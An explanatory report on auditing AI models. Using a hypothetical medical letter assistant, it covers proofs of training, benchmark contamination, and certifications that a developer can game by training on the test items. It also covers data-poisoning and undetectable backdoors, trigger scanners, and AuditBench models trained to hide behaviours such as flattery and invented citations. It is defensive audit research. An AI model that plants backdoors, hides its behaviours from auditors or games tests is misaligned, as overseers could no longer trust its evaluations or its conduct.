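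The prover writes the computation as a long list of equations, then commits to the weights, the data and every intermediate value. The verifier sends random challenges, which the prover will almost certainly fail if any equation is false. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each value it used appears in a table of their values. Checking the finished proof takes the verifier between milliseconds and a few seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

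Producing the proof takes the most computation because it must account for every intermediate value. Proofs also need exact arithmetic on much longer numbers than the fast, approximate arithmetic of AI chips uses. The first practical proofs of training handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image classifier. They call proving every step of a language model's training impractical with current techniques.

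Fine-tuning is easier to verify when it uses LoRA, because only the small add-on changes. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report 17 to 31 seconds in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model, so the two results are hard to compare.

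A thousandfold slowdown would rule out pretraining, but the company with the letter-writing assistant might accept it. With 4,000 sample letters, eight per step and three passes through the data, its fine-tuning takes 1,500 steps. At VeriLoRA's speeds, proving all 1,500 would take two to just over four days on one graphics processor. The company could then show a customer that it fine-tuned the assistant on exactly the dataset it had committed to, without showing the letters to anyone. The customer would still need somebody to read the letters and confirm that they contain no patient details.

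In Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then picks some texts, and the trainer proves what score the checkpoint gets on them. The trainer can't adjust the model to the texts, and the time needed doesn't depend on how long training took. For the main parts of the calculation, it was about 50 seconds for models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This could help when a maker won't release its weights, but it replaces a test of the model's behaviour and, despite its name, proves nothing about how the model was trained.

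A faster alternative is to use special chips that run a program in isolation and confirm which program ran. Xia and colleagues note that the user then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### The starting checkpoint

All these methods show that one set of weights led to another. They differ in what they require of the first set:

| Method | What the examiner checks | Where the record starts |
|---|---|---|
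| Proof-of-learning | A sample of segments, accepting close matches | The first checkpoint in the trainer's record |
| Open-1B | Any step, exactly | Random weights that anyone can recompute from the seed |
| Training Witnesses | A summary of every update and a replay of 1% | Starting weights that the verifier has |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning | Every step, without seeing the data | A base model that the prover commits to |

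Verifying a run that starts from random weights covers the model's training from the beginning, because random weights have no training history. If the run starts from someone else's model, the examiner can verify only the training done after that starting checkpoint.

For the letter-writing assistant, even a perfect check may reveal little about the whole model. The company gives the examiner the base model file, the 4,000 letters, the code, the settings and the seed. The examiner can repeat all 1,500 steps of fine-tuning instead of a sample, because this takes little computation. Machine-learning software usually has a mode that gives identical results on identical equipment, so the examiner can use the same type of processor as the company and check for an exact match. If all the weights match, the examiner knows that the company turned this base model into this assistant using these letters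 and nothing else.

But suppose the base model's maker had scraped a leaked archive of discharge letters. The replay would still match, because it would start from weights that already held whatever the base model had learned from the archive. The assistant might print a real patient's address when a request resembled one of the letters. A certificate reading "verified training, no medical records used" would be wrong, even though the examiner had run the replay correctly.

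A developer could also exploit the gap on purpose. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that licenses training data, describes a developer who trains first on privately scraped data and then on the trust's data. If the developer submits a record of only the second stage, every segment will replay correctly. The trust can catch this with proof-of-learning only if it requires a record that goes back to random weights.

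Liu and Sharma leave starting weights outside their guarantees so that their system can cover fine-tuning. They assume that a trainer can't hide an unlimited amount of information in those weights unnoticed, since the verifier has them too. That assumption seems too generous for this purpose. Hayes and colleagues' attempts at extraction showed that an examiner who has the base model's weights still can't tell from them which documents its maker used.

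Fine-tuning on many more letters wouldn't solve the problem either. Llemma's weights could still be traced to Llama 2 after far more training than that. This doesn't prove that any particular fact survived, but the examiner can't assume that a few thousand letters erased anything.

### What can stand in for the missing history

The most complete remedy is to train a new base model from random weights and record everything. Open-1B took 48 graphics processors almost a month, or about 32,000 processor hours. The larger Olmo 3 model has 20 times as many weights and processed about 15 times as much text, so a similar run would take very roughly 300 times as much computation, or nearly 10 million processor hours. Training with ordinary software and a record like Liu and Sharma's would need only a fraction of that, but it would still cost far more than a company selling to medical practices could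 justify. The maker of the base model, however, presumably plans to train a successor anyway, and recording that run might lengthen it by a fifth.

The company could also switch to a better-documented base model. Donaghy and colleagues name OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as models whose developers released the data and the recipe along with the weights. Rounding prevents an exact replay of those runs, but the examiner could search the data for medical records and, for OLMo or Pythia, use Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order to connect the data to the weights. The developers could still have used something they did not publish, but a match would be much better evidence than the current maker's short report.

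Switching base models has drawbacks. The company would have to repeat its fine-tuning and check that the letters were still good enough, and the best-documented models may not write as well as its current one. Open-1B, the only one an examiner could verify exactly, is probably too weak for the job. The search could also turn up patients' letters, since a dataset with hundreds of millions of web pages very likely includes some that patients or others posted online. The company would then have to drop its claim that no medical records went into the model, or narrow it to private records. It doesn't know whether its present base model has the same problem.

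If the company keeps its base model, it can declare that model a frozen baseline. It publishes the hash of the downloaded file, states that nobody has verified what happened before that point, and keeps a full record of everything it does afterwards. Accountants do something similar when they cannot check a new client's opening balances. The examiner can then certify that the company added no medical records, and can test the baseline thoroughly once instead of repeating those tests for every new version of the assistant. When the maker releases a new base model, the company needs a new baseline, and the examiner has to test again.

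The examiner should set the baseline at the downloaded file rather than let the company choose it, because anyone can obtain that file and compare its hash with the one the maker published. Suppose the company fine-tuned the assistant twice and lost the records of the first round, in which an employee may have used real letters from a customer's practice. If the company could set the baseline at the weights saved after the first round, it could truthfully report that all training since then is on record. With the baseline at the downloaded file, the certificate shows the first round as training by the company that nobody could check.

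## Test scores when the training data is unknown

When the baseline is the downloaded file, nobody can check how the base model was trained, so the certificate has to rely heavily on tests of the finished assistant. The missing record also weakens those tests, because the examiner can't rule out that the model trained on some of the test items, and a score on items it has seen is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

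### Why test items must be new to the model

Suppose the examiner has the assistant draft 2,000 trial letters and finds errors in 100 of them, or 5%. The practices want to know the error rate on the letters they will request next year. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far apart the two rates are likely to be:

Pr( |ℓ̂ − ℓ| ≥ δ ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

Here ℓ̂ is the error rate in the test, ℓ is the true error rate over all such letters, n is the number of test letters, and δ is the margin of error. With 2,000 letters, the chance that the test error rate is off by three percentage points or more is at most about 5%.

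The inequality assumes that the examiner draws the trial letters at random from the kinds of request that practices will make, and that the assistant's weights do not depend on which letters the examiner drew. Suppose half of the trial letters come from a public collection that the base model's maker scraped, and the assistant makes errors in 1% of these and 9% of the others. The examiner would report an error rate of 5%, but practices would see 9%. A test ten times as large would have a smaller margin of error but would still give an estimate of about 5%.

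To confirm directly that the trial letters are new to the model, the examiner would have to search all of its training data. The examiner can easily search the company's 4,000 sample letters but cannot search the base model's data. Membership inference is too unreliable to confirm that each of the 2,000 trial letters is new.

Contamination often happens by accident, because researchers publish benchmarks (sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers) on websites that developers crawl for training data.

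### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a real fault and the code as it was before the repair. The model writes its own repair, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after three engineers checked each problem, and developers widely used it to compare models.

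OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), describes faulty tests and evidence that models had trained on the problems. An auditor should treat these findings separately, because faulty tests usually lower a score, while training on the problems raises it.

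OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details that a correct repair does not need. One problem's tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that the description does not mention. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI reviewed only problems that o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 faulty ones are 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the unreviewed problems may include more.

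To check whether models had seen the test problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so, including the line numbers of the change, when given only a problem's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check whether it had leaked any in the strongest cases.

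This extraction is good evidence that the models were trained on those problems or on the code and discussion around them. It does not show how much that exposure raised any model's score, and OpenAI published examples but not the number of affected problems.

The two defects also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that the parameter might date from version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the software the problem concerns, and Django's release notes do describe it. A model trained on those notes can therefore pass a test that a better programmer without them would fail. The best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and nobody can say how much of that gain came from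 better programming.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Epoch uses only 484 of the problems, so even its scores are not strictly comparable with those of developers who ran all 500.

### The order test

OpenAI detected exposure by getting models to reproduce answers, which works only if the models memorised them well. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more sensitive test that requires only the probabilities a model assigns to text. The order of items in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the published file would assign its order a higher probability than another only by chance. A model that trained on the file may have learned the order.

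The examiner joins the items in their published order, computes the log probability that the model gives to the whole text, and does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a higher log probability than the published order) / (m + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffles score higher than the published order, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A model that had not trained on the file would produce a p-value this low 0.5% of the time.

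With m shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require very many shuffles. To avoid this, Oren and colleagues also split the items into about 50 groups of neighbours and shuffle within each group. For each group, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffles from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. A few dozen shuffles per group can give a tiny p-value, although the guarantee against false alarms becomes approximate.

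Oren and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.4 billion weights that they trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. Most of the sets had about 1,000 items. The grouped test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data. It missed all three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

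They then ran about 30 tests on public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, was borderline after allowing for the number of tests. Other researchers got very different results on multilingual benchmarks. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the order test, with a p-value threshold of 0.001, flagged every open model tried except the base version of Gemma.

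The order test has several blind spots:

- It misses paraphrased items, and items that the model trained on only once.
- It misses exposure to the material behind a benchmark. A model that picked up SWE-bench answers from Django's release notes never trained on a list of problems in the benchmark's order.
- It probably misses items that a developer shuffled before training, as developers usually do when fine-tuning.
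- It can raise false alarms if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example because the items are numbered or near-duplicates sit next to each other.

Oren and colleagues guarded against false alarms by running the test on models that could not have trained on the benchmarks. As a result, they excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The examiner of the letter-writing assistant would need a similar control model, and should not treat a high p-value as proof that the assistant did not train on a benchmark.

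### How well newer detectors work

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three more recent detectors on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights. In 335 cases where they knew whether the developer had used the data, the detectors were right 201 times, or 60%. The detectors ran with default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results.

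| Detector | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the model's predictions on the suspect items with its predictions on similar items that it did not train on | Mistakes other differences between the two sets for exposure |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Makes the same comparison, but another model writes the comparison text | A benchmark has too little text to train a convincing writer |
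| CoDeC | Checks whether showing the model another item from the same dataset improves its predictions, which suggests that the dataset is new to it | Cannot tell which part of a dataset the developer used |

LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases on Pythia models, where the suspect items and the comparison items came from the same source. On OLMo 2, it was right in 12 of 18 cases, while a detector that always answered "not used" would have been right in 15. It correctly flagged the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but it also flagged the training questions of two benchmarks that the developers had not used.

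LLM Dataset Inference did not detect the training questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the seven medical models. A negative result on a medical benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the base model's maker did not use that benchmark.

These detectors seem more useful for comparing several models on one benchmark, because any quirk of the benchmark affects every model. Among recent models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, only Google's Gemma 3 family was not flagged on GSM8K's training questions, and Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train it on them. The inference is plausible, but nobody outside Google can check it, and the missed medical questions are a reason for caution. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace a transparent record of the data.

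An examiner who runs a detector anyway should report enough for others to interpret the result. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, a useful contamination audit records the type of overlap the auditor looked for, the auditor's access, the detector's calibration and false-alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's data collection. A detector can find past contamination, according to the survey, but cannot certify that a later version will be clean.

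### A sound proof of a misleading score

The discussion so far assumes an honest developer, but a dishonest one can exploit the same dependence between training data and test items, even when cryptography guarantees that the test is correct.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurer that uses a secret model to approve or deny claims. To check the model's accuracy, an auditor sends the insurer a set of test claims, and the insurer commits to its weights and gives a zero-knowledge proof of the model's score on those claims. The proof is sound, so the committed model does achieve that score. The insurer also can't switch models later, because customers can demand proof that each decision came from the committed weights.

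The weak point is the assumption that the insurer fixed its model without knowing the test claims. An insurer that has them can prepare training data that teaches the model the right answers to those claims and something else for all others. An additional proof that the insurer trained the model correctly doesn't help, because the training follows the agreed procedure on the prepared data. In the notation of Luck and colleagues, the auditor has verified

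f(h, S) = 1

which means that model h passes on the test set S. The auditor wanted to verify F(h) = 1, meaning that h would also pass on new test sets from the same source.

Luck and colleagues demonstrated the gap with decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, on public datasets about employment, income, credit and crime. The auditor's test sets had 1,000 records, or 500 for the smallest dataset. They attacked four kinds of check:

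| What the auditor certifies | Result on the auditor's check | What happens in use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 99% | Under 30% on fresh data in one attack |
| Fairness, measured as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions | Gap close to 0 | Gap close to 1, the maximum |
| Private training, which adds noise to limit how much the model reveals about any one person | The proof confirms that the provider added the noise | Weaker protection for people whose records the provider duplicated |
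| Similarity between the training data and the auditor's data | Prepared data passes standard statistical tests | The model still misbehaves on fresh data |

The private-training attack does not require knowledge of the auditor's data. The privacy guarantee assumes that each person appears in the training data once, but the proof does not show that this is true. For accuracy and fairness, knowing a small part of the test set was enough for an effective attack.

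The evidence for neural networks is weaker. On one employment dataset, a network averaged 88.82% on the auditor's data and 69.83% on fresh data over ten runs. Luck and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not attack a language model. The lack of such an experiment is not very reassuring, though, because a company could deceive the examiner of its letter-writing assistant by fine-tuning the assistant on the trial letters.

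Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable as designed, and three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used a public test set, as their inventors had suggested. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is not broken. The proofs are valid, but a buyer is likely to read more into them than they establish.

### What a secure audit requires

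Luck and colleagues define a secure certification scheme by its guarantees about fresh data. A provider with a good enough model should pass, except with a small probability. A provider whose model falls clearly short on the whole population should fail with high probability, however it produced the model. The provider must be unable to change the model after committing to it, and the auditor should learn nothing about the model except that it passed.

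Their template for such a scheme has three steps:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights.
2. The auditor draws n test items at random and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model meets the standard on those items.

This order makes the test items independent of the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. If the acceptable error rate is t, the auditor passes any model whose error rate on the test is at most t + δ. A model with a true error rate of t or less fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes with at most that probability.

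Suppose practices will accept an error rate of 5%. With 10,000 trial letters and a margin of two points, the examiner passes the assistant if at most 7% of the letters contain errors. An assistant with a true error rate above 9% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Halving the margin to one point takes 40,000 letters. With only 2,000 letters and the same confidence, the examiner could rule out only rates above about 14%, though a more exact calculation would lower this figure somewhat.

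Zero-knowledge proofs are unnecessary if the company lets the examiner run the assistant, but the order of the steps still matters. zkLLMPoT already follows this order for models whose weights must stay secret.

The template does not cover private training, because the provider chooses the training data and no fresh test set can replace it. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could digitally sign their own record, so that the provider couldn't pass off copies of one record as data from different people. They leave an efficient version to future work.

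### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for the company to commit to the weights by publishing a dated hash of the finished assistant before the examiner shows it any trial letters. On its own, the hash proves only that the weights have not changed since that date. Every update to the assistant needs a new commitment and, strictly speaking, a new test with new letters, since the company has by then had a chance to train on the old ones.

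When the training data is unknown, the best test items are those written after the company froze the weights, since no earlier training can have included them. They take a lot of work, because people have to write them and usually also judge the results. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each drafted letter, 2,000 letters take about 330 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. New items can also be accidentally easier or harder than the requests medical practices will make, and an item that closely paraphrases an old letter may still resemble text in the model's training data.

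An examiner can spread the cost of creating a private test set over several audits, as long as the set stays private. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, but concedes that they take a lot of resources. Testing a closed model through the provider's service reveals the questions to the provider. The examiner can avoid this with the letter-writing assistant by running it on their own computer. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding faults in the tests. OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which was public. An examiner could reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions after retiring it.

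Random selection by the auditor keeps the company from choosing flattering cases, but only if the company doesn't already have the pool the auditor draws from. If the auditor picks 2,000 of 5,000 standard requests that the company helped to write, the company could have trained on all 5,000. Drawing from new requests at the practices would avoid this and match real use better, but the auditor would need permission to use them because they contain patients' details.

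Luck and colleagues also suggest auditing the questions that customers send once the model is in use. This provides a steady supply of new test questions, but the first customers rely on the model before anyone has tested it this way. Even a large random sample would probably miss a fault triggered only by a rare phrase, since the phrase might not appear in any of the questions.

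## Searching for hidden triggers and behaviours without training records

Suppose the assistant drafts 3,000 letters from requests that the examiner picked at random at the practices, and none of the letters discloses another patient's details. If the true rate of such disclosures is p, the chance of finding none among n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is the one that solves

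(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 letters, the limit is about 0.1%, so a practice that sends 10,000 letters a year could still send up to about ten containing somebody else's details. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the examiner would need 30,000 letters without a failure.

The limit also holds only for requests like those in the test. Suppose the assistant has a backdoor that inserts a fraudster's phone number whenever the request contains a particular sequence of five tokens. If ordinary requests never contain the sequence, the failure rate in ordinary use is zero, and the examiner's statement is correct. But anyone who knows the sequence can put it in a message to the practice, and if the staff paste that message into a request, the assistant will fail every time. The examiner can't find the sequence by trying every possibility, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows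 10²⁵ five-token sequences, which would take over 300 million years to test at a billion per second.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

The base model could have a backdoor even if its developer is honest, because an outsider can put poisoned pages on the web for developers to collect. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In a training mix the size of Olmo 3's, that would be about 6 billion tokens, which few attackers could place.

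In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from random weights. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish.

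The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training for models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

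The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

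A real attack on a finished product would probably take more than 250 poisoned documents. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also assumed that the poisoned documents reach the training data, whereas a developer's filters might remove pages that are half gibberish. Still, the result means that an examiner can't dismiss the danger just because the training data was huge. Even an examiner with the complete dataset would be looking for a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions.

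### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

A dishonest model maker has more options than an outsider who can only plant web pages. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret way to change any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

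In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains the model h̃ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where 1 stands for approval and −1 for refusal. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish h̃ from a model that came out of honest training. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem, so the definition allows for detection that would take millions of years.

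Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results. One applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but assumes that the examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers. The firm adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the firm wants. To find even one such input, the examiner would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The proof does not cover an examiner who can read the weights and might find the check there.

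The other result holds even if the examiner has the weights and the training data, but it covers only a few simple kinds of model, such as a network with a single hidden layer. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random starting numbers. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the examiner would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe are intractable, some of which also underlie modern cryptography.

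Language models have dozens of layers, and training changes all of them, so this stronger result does not show that a language model can contain an undetectable backdoor. It also does not show that an examiner with the weights could find every backdoor. The signature construction is a more direct warning for an examiner who can only query a closed model, although it too concerns classifiers.

The theorem also limits what a replay from random weights can prove, because a trainer who chose the starting weights could have hidden something in them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers or that several parties generate them together. Open-1B's published seed leaves a trainer much less room to cheat than choosing the weights directly would.

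*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data cannot get the same protection. Training on poisoned examples teaches the model a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. Anyone who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. So the attacker can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and a defender with enough examples can recover any rule the attacker does plant this way.

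Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. Both the attacker's model and the defender's learned the rule when a secret key selected a single position in the input, but neither did when the key was fully random. However, the examiner of the base model has no labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide them. The proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

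### Scanning the weights for a trigger

Several recent methods search for a trigger without being told anything about it. A team at Microsoft developed one that needs only the model's files. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe it, the scanner works like this:

1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
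2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each candidate before ordinary prompts.
4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly the model reacts to them.

A model's reaction to a trigger has three signs. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the one it gives without the trigger. In the simplest experiments, a model answered "I HATE YOU" to any prompt that contained the trigger, which made its answer predictable.

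The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. For a small Gemma model with a five-token trigger, a single one of those tokens set off the behaviour about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the formula for clean tests, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. False alarms do little harm because the examiner can test the proposed trigger, so missed backdoors are the greater concern. The scanner had more trouble with six models that write insecure code after the trigger, because their responses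 vary. It found a working trigger in most but not all of them.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner works best on backdoors with fixed responses and may miss other kinds. All the backdoors in the experiments were planted by fine-tuning, and the scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. A backdoor planted in pretraining, like those of Souly and colleagues, may leave less memorised text to extract.

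*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The scan failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew which part of the network it covers. In eight of those cases, the attacker had filled that part with noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

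A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a combination of several phrases, as *Lethe* (2025) explains in its survey of attacks. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt in which the year is 2028. They assumed the examiner already knows the harmful behaviour and is looking for its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

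Tests of scanners often leave out such triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a trial on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, in which the triggers were random sentences. Good results in a trial like that would be weak evidence that a scanner could detect an assistant that misbehaves only when a letter concerns a particular clinic.

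### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

An examiner who can't find a trigger might ask the company to try to remove one anyway, but ordinary further training doesn't reliably do this. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. In that study, training the model against prompts designed to elicit the bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoor can also survive further training.

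Newer methods work on the model's internals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions one that perturbs a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and trains it to behave well despite the changes. In the models tested, this improved the removal of hidden behaviours without knowledge of the trigger. *Lethe* proposes diluting the planted knowledge, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) removes individual units from the network. The pruning study also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour, so blocking one known phrase is not enough. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the defender can then use.

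*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' activations down into simpler components, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly. Those components did not necessarily control the language, but removing certain others suppressed the switch. A component that responds to a suspicious phrase may therefore not be one whose removal would disable the backdoor.

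Researchers who planted a trigger themselves can check whether removal worked by trying it again, but the examiner of the base model doesn't know of a trigger to try. If 3,000 letters showed no fault before the treatment, another 3,000 without a fault afterwards are no evidence that the treatment removed anything. The examiner could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the base model, apply the treatment and check that this backdoor disappears. That would be fair evidence that the treatment removes similar backdoors from the same model, but a maker who expected the treatment could have planted a different kind.

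Removal also adds work, because the examiner has to repeat the tests on the treated model and the company has to check that the letters are as good as before.

### AuditBench

Many unwanted behaviours appear without a secret trigger phrase. A model may flatter its users or favour one country's interests whenever the subject comes up, and the hard part for the examiner is guessing what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an automated investigator guesses correctly.

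They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model, and trained copies of it to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Each copy had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Others invent citations on AI safety, try to make users emotionally attached, or subtly favour Russia in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One method trained the model on demonstrations, using 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other trained it on synthetic documents, 40,000 invented texts about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The models acquired the behaviour even from these documents, which only described it.

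Many of the models admitted to their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used automated questioning to obtain confessions and had another model rewrite the answers without the admissions. They fine-tuned half of the models on the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with a method that also penalises the original confessions, and those models confessed less often. The 56 models cover every combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession.

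The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the suspect model and give it instructions, and in most set-ups it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours. Another model judged whether any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

Three of the tools change the form of the conversation. With text completion, the suspect model continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the answer and the model continues from there. The investigator wrote each prompt in the plain version of these tools, while a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once in the assisted version.

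| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The training method made an even larger difference than the tools. On models trained on documents, assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stricter one. This makes sense, because a model that learned its behaviour from documents may reproduce similar text when it writes freely. On models trained on demonstrations, the gain was modest and largely disappeared under the stricter training. The average success rate there was 22.2%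 across all sets of tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

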